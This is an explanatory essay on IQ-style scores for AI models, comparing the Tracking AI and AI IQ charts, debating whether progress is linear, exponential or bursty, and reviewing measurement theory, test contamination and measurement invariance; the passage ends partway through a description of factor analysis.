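# AI progress on IQ-style scales: whether it is linear, exponential or in bursts, and what the shape means for risk

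## The charts that give AI systems an IQ

An IQ-style score places an AI system on the scale psychologists use for human intelligence tests. Since 2024, a few websites have published such scores for the leading chatbots and plotted them by date. The charts are popular because anybody can read them. The line starts well below the average human and, two or three years later, ends above 98 or 99 percent of people.

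The shape of that line matters to people who work on AI safety because much of their work depends on having time between a warning and a disaster. When a model does limited harm, or does worryingly well on a test of a dangerous skill, developers and governments have until the next few models to respond. If scores rise by the same amount every month, people can roughly predict when models will reach a given level. If the rise accelerates, each gain of the same size takes less time than the last. If scores stay flat and then jump, the warning and the danger can come in the same release. Maxim Lott, who makes the older of the two best-known charts, wrote in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) that ranking the models helps him think about existential risk from AI.

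### What an IQ of 130 means

To make an IQ test, psychologists give a set of questions to a large sample of people, called the norming sample, and rank the results. They then convert each rank to a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* puts about 1 person in 6 above 115, 1 in 40 above 130 and 1 in 750 above 145. An IQ therefore reflects a person's rank within the sample. Someone who gets 28 questions right has an IQ of 130 if only 1 person in 40 does better, and a much lower IQ if half the sample does.

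AI researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare systems instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. The best systems available at a given date make up the frontier. A chart with a single line for "AI" normally follows the frontier, so the line jumps from one company's model to another's as they overtake each other.

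### Linear, exponential, burst

Growth is linear when each period adds the same amount, as in 80, 90, 100, 110, 120. It is exponential when each period multiplies by the same factor, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, 160. Exponential growth can be slow, though people often use the word to mean "fast", and over a short stretch it can be very hard to tell from linear growth. A score that starts at 100 reaches 121 after two years if it grows by 10 percent a year, and 120 if it grows by 10 points a year. That one-point difference is less than one question is worth on most IQ tests.

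A burst is a rise much larger than the preceding trend predicts for the time it took. In the series 80, 82, 84, 104, 106, the rise from 84 to 104 is a burst, because the score went up by 20 points in one period after rising by 2 points per period. If ten periods had passed between those two readings, the rise would have matched the trend. So a chart that omits dates, or replaces them with version numbers, cannot show whether there was a burst.

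### Tracking AI

Lott's website, Tracking AI, began with a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles that get progressively harder, with a 25-minute time limit. The example on its page shows a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker chooses which of six shapes belongs in the gap. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers.

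When Lott first showed such puzzles to chatbots as pictures, all of them failed. He noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes used the right logic on a picture it had misread. So in March 2024 he described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory have drawn them, and gave the descriptions to each model twice. ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, for an IQ of 85.

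That is also the lowest IQ that Mensa Norway reports. For weaker models, Lott extended the scale downwards himself at 3 points a question, which is what a question is worth at that end of the range. On this scale, random guessing earns an IQ of 63.5, a floor that readers of the charts seldom hear about. A model that guesses among six options would average 35 ÷ 6, or about 5.8, right answers. That is 7.2 fewer than ChatGPT-4 got, which lowers the IQ by about 21.5 points.

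Lott was the first to draw a trend from these scores. According to Best of AI's summary of his post, Anthropic's Claude-1 scored 64, Claude-2 scored 18 points more, and Claude-3 another 19, which took it to 101 and past the human average. Lott extrapolated that at this pace, AI models would get perfect scores in about 4 to 10 years. The gains form a straight line only if they are measured per version and Claude-1's score is taken at face value. Guessing alone would score 64, so Claude-1's true level was somewhere at or below that floor. Anthropic released Claude-2 four months after Claude-1, and Claude-3 almost eight months after that, so the gain per month fell by nearly half. Two years after the forecast, the top models scored 145 on this test.

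The procedure has since become more regular. According to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), models that can read images now get the original pictures and the others get the verbal version. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI repeats the question up to ten times and counts the latest answer. The published score can also be an average. In April 2025, Tao Daily described the score for OpenAI's o3 as a rolling average of seven runs.

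The puzzles in a public test, and their solutions, may be in the text that companies train their models on. Lott faced this problem when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It got 25 of the 35 puzzles right. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* noted that scores had barely moved in the months before, and put o1 ahead of nine people in ten, which corresponds to an IQ of about 119. To check that o1 had not already seen the answers, Lott wrote new questions and kept them off the internet. o1 kept a large lead over the other models on these questions too. Its gain of nearly 20 points after months of little movement is about as clear a burst as can be found on either of the two sites.

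Since then Tracking AI has had two series, with different trends. On the public test, o3 led a 2025 ranking with 135. In April 2026 xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image-reading version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro shared the lead at 145, according to the full table in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026). Mreža presents this as a gain of ten points in a year, but most of it came early. GPT-5.1 Pro already had 144 in NDTV Profit's *Grok Outsmarts The Field*, which must date from late November 2025 or soon after, judging by the models in it. The test has 35 questions, so it also has a maximum score, and a model close to that score has little room left to improve.

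The offline series is more interesting because memorised answers cannot easily explain its scores. Its top score reportedly rose from about 80 in May 2024 to 130 in October 2025 and then stayed level. The May figure is uncertain because Lott wrote the offline questions only when o1 appeared, in September 2024. It presumably belongs to an older model that he tested later and plotted at its release date. The October figure is uncertain too, since NDTV Profit had the leader, Grok-4 Expert Mode, at 126 in late November 2025. Both numbers may be right, because a rolling average can slip by a few points from month to month. By about the beginning of May 2026 the leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 130, according to Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026).

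But "stayed level" is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, becoming the first model to pass 130, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable was second with 130. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, described a year in which successive flagship models, from o3 onwards, had stalled just below 130.

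The six points amount to only two more right answers if a question on the offline test is worth about as much as Lott estimated for the Mensa test. Oddly, several versions of GPT-5.6, including one that reads images, all scored exactly 136. They may have reached the test's maximum score, in which case the series will go flat again however capable the next models are.

### AI IQ

The second chart appeared in May 2026 and spread on social media within a week. It comes from AI IQ, a site run by Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor who co-founded the blockchain platform Stacks. Shea converts existing results from 12 benchmarks into IQ scores, without giving the models an IQ test (VentureBeat, 2026).

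He first sorts the benchmarks into four "dimensions". The abstract dimension has two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Mathematics has two problem sets from FrontierMath, plus AIME and ProofBench. Programming has Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified and SciCode. The academic dimension has Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and GPQA Diamond, which are collections of very hard exam and research questions.

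For each benchmark Shea then draws a curve that turns a percentage into an IQ. VentureBeat quotes the site's own term for these, "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". Easier benchmarks, and those whose answers are more likely to have leaked into training data, get a low ceiling, so that a perfect result on an easy test cannot push a model far up the scale. Harder ones keep a high ceiling. The last step is a plain average of the four dimension scores:

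IQ = ¼ (IQ_Abstract + IQ_Math + IQ_Prog + IQ_Acad)

A model that scores 140, 140, 130 and 120 on the four dimensions thus gets 132.5. Shea reportedly added a fifth dimension later. If the formula is still a plain average, a score of 110 on the new dimension lowers that model's result to 128, even though the model hasn't changed. Early and late editions of the chart are therefore not strictly comparable.

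A model must have scores in at least two of the four dimensions, and the calculation lowers its IQ if benchmarks are missing. Shea intends this to stop companies from improving a model's standing by leaving out bad results. But it may also make the rise in IQ over time look too steep, because fewer people run a 2023 model on the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, so old models are more likely to have gaps and score lower than they deserve.

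Scores rose from about 75 for OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo in October 2023 to about 136 for GPT-5.5 in mid-May 2026. That is 61 points in 31 months, or roughly 2 points a month. The next four models were close together: Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at about 132, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro near 131, and Opus 4.6 at about 129.

How far the shape of this line reflects the models, and how far it reflects the curves, is hard to say. Suppose a model solves 50 percent of a benchmark one year and 80 percent the next. If the curve assigns those results 120 and 130, the chart rises by 10 points, and if Shea had drawn it a little steeper at the top, the same two results would have given 20. The site shows the general form of each curve, but the raw data and the exact transformations are not public, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation with other curves and see whether the line stays as straight. (Many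 critics reject the whole idea of a single number for systems so uneven in what they can do.)

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* gives AI systems an IQ-style score that stays closer to what an IQ is, because it is based on counting people. American mathematics competitions have successive levels, and the number of students who reach each one is known, out of a birth cohort of about 4.1 million. About one person in 750 has an IQ of 145 or higher, which is about 5,500 people in that cohort, so a level that 5,500 young Americans reach in a year corresponds to an IQ of 145. The first AI system to reach that level gets the same score. This method doesn't need a hand-drawn curve, but it covers only mathematics and treats everyone who never entered a competition as someone who would have lost.

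### The same models, several curves

The table sets out the leader's score at each date, from the reports above.

| Date | Tracking AI, public Mensa test | Tracking AI, offline test | AI IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | | about 75 (GPT-4-turbo) |
| March 2024 | 101 (Claude-3) | | |
| 2025 ranking | 135 (o3) | | |
| Late November 2025 | 144 (GPT-5.1 Pro) | 126 (Grok-4 Expert Mode) | |
| Spring 2026 | 145 (Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, GPT-5.4 Pro) | 130 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | about 136 (GPT-5.5) |
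| July 2026 | | 136 (GPT-5.6) | |

The three sets of scores suggest different shapes of progress, and at least some of the difference must come from how each set measures IQ, because the companies and most of the model families are the same throughout. The public Mensa scores rose by 43 points in the twenty months to November 2025 and by one point in the next five months, which could be used to argue that AI progress is slowing down. The offline scores fit a pattern of plateaus and steps. AI IQ's average gain of 2 points a month fits steady growth, but a rise from 75 to 136 in sudden steps over the same period would give the same average.

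Individual models show how much a score can depend on how the test is given. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 129 on AI IQ and 130 on the Mensa test in words, but 82 on the same Mensa puzzles as pictures. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 145 in pictures and 73 in words, which is only about three questions better than guessing. Its picture score is at the level of 1 person in 750, so its low score in words seems more likely to come from a fault in how it received the questions or gave its answers than from an inability to solve the puzzles. A chart that follows only the leader hides such cases, because it always uses the best-scoring version.

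Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ". TechCrunch quoted him in February 2025, in an article that Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* reproduces. People who repeat the quotation tend to drop the first half of the sentence, in which Altman called the idea "not scientifically accurate" and "just a vibe". His remark implies linear growth of 15 points a year, but both sites have recorded faster growth. AI IQ's line rises by about 24 points a year, and the public Mensa leader gained 44 points in the 25 months from March 2024 to April 2026, or about 21 a year.

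*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a similar unit but ties the gain to effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. GPT-4 did about one human standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams where the spread of human results is known, and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The post's rule of thumb is therefore one standard deviation for every tenfold increase, "with big error bars". If this rule and Altman's were both right, effective compute would be growing about tenfold a year. The post also describes faster progress on competitive programming and on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, where o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the model before. OpenAI released all three within seven months, so on those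 two kinds of problem its models improved as much in little more than half a year as Altman's rule would predict for two years.

Two other measures of AI progress don't use IQ points. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four to get a score. ECI scores can look like IQs, with o1 at about 143 in Epoch AI's table, but they have no connection with the distribution of human IQ scores. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, in minutes or hours, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon. IQ points don't allow this kind of comparison, because an IQ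 of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70.

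## Whether one IQ point is always the same amount

A straight line on an IQ chart means steady progress only if the step from 100 to 115 is as large an improvement as the step from 130 to 145. If the higher step is a bigger improvement, the progress of AI systems that gain 15 points every year is speeding up, and if it is smaller, their progress is slowing down. Nobody can tell which from the chart, because both steps take up the same height.

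### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what people can validly do with the numbers. An ordinal scale shows only which of two things has more of a quality. In Stevens's example, the hardness of minerals, topaz is 8 on the usual scale, corundum 9 and diamond 10 because each can scratch the one before it, but the scratch test doesn't show how much harder each one is.

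On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. This is also true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because both scales set their zero by convention. A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 20°C (about 293 kelvin) is about 3.5 percent hotter than 10°C (about 283 kelvin).

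Stevens listed intelligence scales among the ordinal ones, though he thought their makers were trying to approximate interval scales. By his test, a scale is not an interval scale if it works just as well after all its values are squared. Squaring turns IQs of 100, 115 and 130 into 10,000, 13,225 and 16,900. A school that admits the top 2 percent would still admit the same children, but the two gaps, which were equal before, are now 3,225 and 3,675.

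### Why the shape of an IQ curve is partly a choice

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. For IQ-style scores, the argument goes as follows:

1. "Linear" and "exponential" are claims about the size of gaps.
2. Claims about the size of gaps need an interval scale. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale.
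3. IQ gaps are equal only because test-makers convert ranks to a bell curve. Nobody has checked them against an independent measure of intelligence.
4. So the shape of an IQ curve over time partly reflects that conversion.

"Exponential" can mean that the gains grow exponentially or, in a stronger sense, that the quantity itself does. If a room warms by 1 degree, then 2, then 4, then 8, the gains double in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so an interval scale is enough for the weaker claim. Saying that the temperature itself doubles requires a scale with a true zero.

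A defender of IQ could object to the third premise because the bell curve isn't arbitrary. Many small, independent influences usually add up to something close to a bell curve, as with people's heights. If intelligence works like that, converting ranks to a bell curve recovers the real gaps. But if the influences multiply each other, the real distribution has a long upper tail, as incomes do, and forcing it into a bell curve squeezes the gaps at the top. Each point near the top would then stand for more intelligence than a point near the middle. To find out which is true, researchers would need a measure of intelligence whose units they already trusted.

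An order-preserving relabelling is any change of units that keeps the ranking of scores but may stretch or shrink the gaps between them. If the gaps have no independent meaning, every such relabelling is as good as the original scale, and one of them will turn any curve that always rises into a straight line. That relabelling replaces each score with the date on which the frontier first reached it. In symbols, if the score *s*(*t*) at time *t* always rises, then *s* has an inverse, and the new score is *s*⁻¹(*s*(*t*)) = *t*. Suppose the best scores in five successive years are 60, 61, 65, 90 and 91. Relabelling them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 makes progress linear, relabelling them as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 makes it exponential, and both remove the burst in the fourth year.

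New units can be chosen to straighten only one curve at a time. Once they make Anthropic's curve straight, the same units apply to Google's curve, which may not become straight. If Google's models reach every level six months after Anthropic's, the lag is still six months in the new units.

### One line, three shapes

The date trick is artificial, but the bell curve can convert an IQ score into two quite natural alternatives. One is rarity, where a score reached by one person in N becomes N. The other is the percentage of people who score lower.

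| IQ | People who reach or exceed it | Increase in rarity over the previous row | Percentage of people below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 | | 50 |
| 115 | 1 in 6.3 | 3.2 times | 84 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 7 times | 97.7 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 17 times | 99.87 |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 43 times | 99.997 |

A model family that gains 15 points a year moves down one row a year. Its IQ rises linearly. Its rarity grows faster than exponentially, because the yearly growth factor more than doubles each time. Growth in the percentage of people it beats slows almost to nothing, as it overtakes 34 people in every 100 in the first year but only about one in 750 in the last. All three descriptions are correct, and there is no more reason to treat one as the true scale of capability than another.

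If AI IQ's rise from about 75 to about 136 was a straight line, the frontier passed 105 or so at the halfway point. It overtook about 60 in every 100 people in the first half and only 35 in the second, which looks like a slowdown. The same rise looks like a take-off when measured by the share of people who score at least as high as the frontier, which fell from 1 in 1.05 at the start to 1 in 2.8 at the halfway point and 1 in 122 at the end.

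The choice of units also affects forecasts. Extending the straight line in IQ gives four or five months for the frontier to reach 145, while fitting exponential growth in rarity to the same two readings gives about a year. The readings in between can show which curve has fitted better so far, and that is a decent reason to use it for the next few months. But a better fit is not evidence that equal steps on that curve's scale are equal steps in capability.

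### What an IQ of 200 could mean

Far above 145, even the ranks are mostly guesswork. A norming sample of 2,000 people should include fewer than three who score 145 or more, and only about one such sample in sixteen would include anyone who scores 160 or more. A test-maker would have to test more than 300,000 people to find ten at that level, so test-makers extend the curve by formula or stop reporting scores that high.

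On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. About 1 person in 76 billion would score that high. Since 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive, no sample could contain enough people to set the score.

Early IQ scores were a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who did as well as the average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. The formula doesn't work for adults, whose test performance doesn't keep rising with age, and it makes no sense for a machine.

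One could also extend Lott's rate of 3 points per question above 145, which would give an IQ of 200 for about 18 more correct answers on questions that no human sample has taken. Once a system outscores every human, there is nobody left to rank it against. Researchers can still compare two such systems directly to see which is better, but the formula alone would determine the size of the gap in IQ points.

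### Michell's charge against psychometrics

The argument so far rests on the assumption that IQ roughly measures a real quantity. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, accuses psychometricians, the researchers who study mental testing, of accepting that abilities are quantities without seriously testing the idea, and of failing to notice that it needs a test.

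Michell argues that order doesn't imply quantity. For an attribute to be a quantity, its levels must also add up, as lengths do. The difference between two lengths is itself a length, which can be compared with any other. Psychologists have some idea why one question is harder than another, but they have no theory of what would make a question require exactly twice the ability. In this paper, Michell says nobody knows whether abilities are quantities or merely ordinal.

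The best reply comes from a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each person an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, on a common scale, and sets the probability of a right answer at

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

The odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are then e^(θ − δ). Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, on every question. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent, two units to 88 percent and three to 95 percent. These steps add fewer and fewer percentage points, but each adds 1 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

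Supporters of the Rasch model make strong claims for it. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* calls it the "necessary and sufficient means" of turning ordinal counts into linear measures. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) answered an earlier version of Michell's charge in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accepted that it was relevant to classical test theory, the older approach based on total scores, but thought it largely irrelevant to item response theory, the family that includes the Rasch model.

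Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. In his 2008 paper, he explains that a good fit doesn't persuade him because test-makers usually start with a large pool of questions and throw out those that fit badly. With enough effort, they could make a test fit almost any model.

He also points to an odd consequence of how the model gets its units. If researchers could remove every source of error, people would always get the questions within their ability right and always fail the rest. The results would then show only the order of people and questions, so the equal steps would disappear even though the observations had become more precise. Lewis partly defends the model by arguing that a question everybody reliably passes or fails gives less information than one on which the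 chance of success rises gradually. But that helps only if the chance of success really depends on ability in this way, and doesn't just reflect lapses of attention and other noise.

A more direct test uses a theory called conjoint measurement. Suppose Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Bob does on question 1, and Bob does at least as well on question 3 as Carol does on question 2. If a person's ability and a question's easiness simply add up, Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Carol does on question 1. A pattern of violations would count against the idea that ability is a quantity. Michell says psychologists have worked out only the simplest of these tests. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically mean passing these tests, but holds that in principle it could.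 *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* accepts the tests as relevant and adds, reasonably, that real data will never pass them perfectly.

Even if the Rasch argument is entirely right, its equal steps are steps in the log-odds of answering test questions correctly, which may not be equal steps in ability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, their odds of a correct answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The first pupil's odds are 2.25 times as good, but, as Lewis points out, nobody would conclude that she is 2.25 times as good at maths. The Rasch argument also doesn't justify the popular AI charts as they stand, because they rest on Mensa's norms and Shea's hand-drawn curves.

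### How temperature got a real scale

Temperature once had the same problem. According to NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each thermometer-maker marked degrees by his own standard. Fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, let makers mark the same two ends of the scale, but the degrees in between still depended on what filled the thermometer. Air, mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so each would give a different halfway point.

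In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a way to choose between them. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the expected temperature, and compared it with the thermometer readings. According to NYU's account of his results, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 in a mixture that should have been at 40, on a scale where water boils at 80. This was good evidence for mercury, but the method assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and people could check that only with a thermometer they already trusted.

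Physicists eventually escaped the circle through theory. From 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based a temperature scale on the theory of heat engines rather than on how any particular substance expands. In its final form, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other. Even so, a reader replying to Lewis pointed out that one could argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same step as going from 100 to 1,000. Physicists keep the usual units because their laws and predictions work well with them.

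Optimists about mental measurement find this history encouraging, and Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, thinks they are right to. He considers Michell's later argument that abilities can't be quantities because the skills needed to go from easy to moderate maths questions differ in kind from those needed to go from moderate to very hard ones. Optimists can answer that ability is an underlying cause of all these skills, not just a list of them. But Larroulet Philippi adds that they then need a quantitative theory of that cause, which nobody has for most human attributes.

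The prospects for AI are mixed. Lewis notes that researchers can reset a model, run it again and remove parts of it, none of which they can do to a person. But AI has few fixed points, and its measures differ far more than the old thermometers did. Mercury was off by 1.4 degrees in 80, while AI progress can appear to be speeding up or slowing down depending on whether it is measured by IQ, percentile or rarity.

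### What order alone can support

Many comparisons hold even if IQ points are not equal in size. A model that scores higher than another on a test still scores higher if the scale is stretched or compressed. Likewise, if the frontier took ten months to get from one model's level to another's, it took ten months on any such scale.

Some gaps can also be compared. The rise from GPT-4-turbo (75 on AI IQ) to GPT-5.5 (136) must be larger than the rise from Opus 4.6 (129) to Opus 4.7 (132), because the first gap contains the second. When neither gap contains the other, people have to rely on judgement, which works for big differences. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland, but they would struggle to say whether China is further from Turkey than Turkey is from Norway. Similarly, a reasonable person can reject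 some relabellings of AI progress as absurd without knowing which one is right.

Counting places in the ranking doesn't help. Lewis imagines that every other company has given up and Anthropic has a far better model ready. Releasing it in one go would move the frontier up one place, but releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way would move it up a hundred and make progress seem much faster.

When an IQ is an average across dimensions, as AI IQ's is, even the ranking of two models with different strengths can depend on units that nobody has been able to justify. A model that scores 100, 100, 140 and 140 on the four dimensions averages 120, so it ranks below one that scores 121 on all four. Squaring every score before averaging changes no ranking within any dimension, but it puts the first model ahead, by 14,800 to 14,641.

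## Whether an IQ test measures the same thing in a machine

A person who scores 136 on a proper IQ test will probably learn a new job quickly and do well in most exams. Psychologists know this because they have followed large numbers of test-takers through school and work. In April 2025, headlines put OpenAI's o3 above 98 percent of humans because it had scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test, and readers could easily assume that the number meant the same for a machine. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

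1. The questions were new to the model.
2. The test measures the same trait in a model as in a person.
3. A single number can summarise what the system is able to do.
4. Where the score comes from benchmarks, as on AI IQ, the conversion into IQ points is justified.

### Questions the model may have seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the web, including benchmark files, blog posts that work through the answers, and sets of practice questions. A company could also add the questions on purpose. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

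One such sign is a much better result on a public test than on a private one. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives Tracking AI's public and private test scores for several models in April 2025.

| Model | Public Mensa test | Offline test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, text version | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, image-reading version | 86 | 97 | −11 |
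| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

The headline about o3 depends heavily on the choice of test, since 1 person in 7 has an IQ of 116 or more but only 1 in 122 has an IQ of 136 or more. The difference in scores isn't a reliable measure of contamination, because the offline questions may be harder, and contamination alone can't explain why the image-reading version of o1 Pro did better on them than on the public ones.

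Contamination probably didn't create the upward trend either. From GPT-4o to o3, the public score rose by 41 points and the offline score by 52. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) reports that the leading public score rose by about 60 points between May 2024 and September 2025, and the leading offline score by about 55. That five-point difference is too small to show much, though Jaš takes the steeper public line as a possible sign of contamination. The public starting figure of about 80 is also doubtful, because Claude-3 had scored 101 on that test two months earlier.

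Researchers can also reword the questions and see whether models do worse. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, by replacing the name of the key person or thing with a description. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 percent. Qwen3-235B, the best of the six, fell from 83 to 69 percent, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24 points to 9.

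Some of that drop must have other causes. An indirect question is harder in itself, because the reader first has to work out what it refers to. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall.

Reddy and Karmakar also took 513 MMLU questions, hid one wrong answer in each, and asked the models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14 percent of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question. Their headline figure of 72.5 percent of questions showing signs of memorisation is much weaker evidence, because it also includes cases where a model restored a missing word in the question, which a good reader can often do from context.

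Even when a test's questions are kept private, a model can train on thousands of similar puzzles, much as a pupil can practise on old exam papers. Most people in the norming sample, whose scores set the IQ scale, haven't done that, so the model may have had more practice than the people it is compared with.

### Whether the trait is the same

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a language model an IQ or personality test to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would pronounce the robot dead if that number were zero. Test-makers choose and calibrate their questions on people, so they have established the link between answers and trait only for people.

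Psychometricians often describe that link with a simple equation. For question *i*,

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait, such as reasoning ability, and X_i is the score on question i. The loading λ_i is how much the score rises per unit of the trait. The intercept α_i is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε_i is noise. The score gives a lot of information about the trait when the loading is high and none when it is zero.

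A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the trait, y is its level, and g is the group. Without this property, the same score can reflect different levels of the trait in different groups.

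Invariance could fail on tasks such as repeating a string of digits, which is standard in IQ tests. People with higher general ability can usually repeat longer strings, so the task's loading is positive. A language model can copy the digits from the text it is given, even if it is poor at reasoning. In models, the task would therefore have a high intercept and a loading close to zero, and a perfect score would be no evidence of intelligence.

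To test for invariance, researchers usually estimate the loadings and intercepts separately in each group and compare them. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a personality test and cite earlier work in which models' answers didn't vary in the same pattern as people's. They also show that comparing averages can easily mislead. On a personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, human averages are often close to 3. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option also ends up near 3, and its average looks human. This evidence is about personality tests, and the paper's case against IQ tests is mostly a fair demand that researchers check them for invariance.

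The existing IQ results aren't encouraging. According to *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, the clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the WAIS-III, a standard clinical IQ test for adults, and found a verbal IQ of 155. If the model was GPT-4, as that article assumes, it also got an IQ of 85 on Lott's descriptions of the Mensa puzzles. If verbal and puzzle scores correlate at 0.6 in people, only about one person in ten million would have a verbal score at least 70 points higher than their puzzle score. Unless one of the two results is wrong, the tests can't both be measuring in GPT-4 what they measure in people.

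A model with a high estimated IQ can also get nothing right in a whole section of a test, which would almost never happen with a person. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models an IQ test suite from 1996. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on the text questions and 103 on the visual ones, but all 18 scored zero in the section that required counting shapes hidden in a larger figure.

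The models could have had some of the relevant ability and still scored zero if every question was too hard, a point Lewis makes about benchmarks in general. The models in the study, which include GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, are also old by now. The leading models of 2026 score 145 on picture puzzles.

Metric invariance, a weaker property, requires only the loadings to match. If it held between people and models, a 15-point gap between two models would represent as much of the trait as a 15-point gap between two people (as far as IQ gaps mean anything), but nobody could tell from the scores where either model stood among people. That would be enough to chart progress, but not to support the claim that o3 is smarter than 98 percent of humans.

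A model's IQ also depends on which people were tested to set the norms. The same answers could give a different IQ with norms from another population. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises comparisons between AI and "humans" because the humans are often whoever was easy to recruit, typically educated people in rich Western countries.

### Whether one number is enough

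A defender of IQ-style scores could give up the comparison with people and still hold that AI models differ mainly along one dimension. Charles Spearman proposed something like this for people in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman attributed this to a general factor, or *g*. Researchers look for a general factor in AI models as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
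2. Rescale each column to the same mean and spread, so that every benchmark counts equally.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that best captures the differences between models.
5. Calculate what share of all the variation in the table this sum accounts for.

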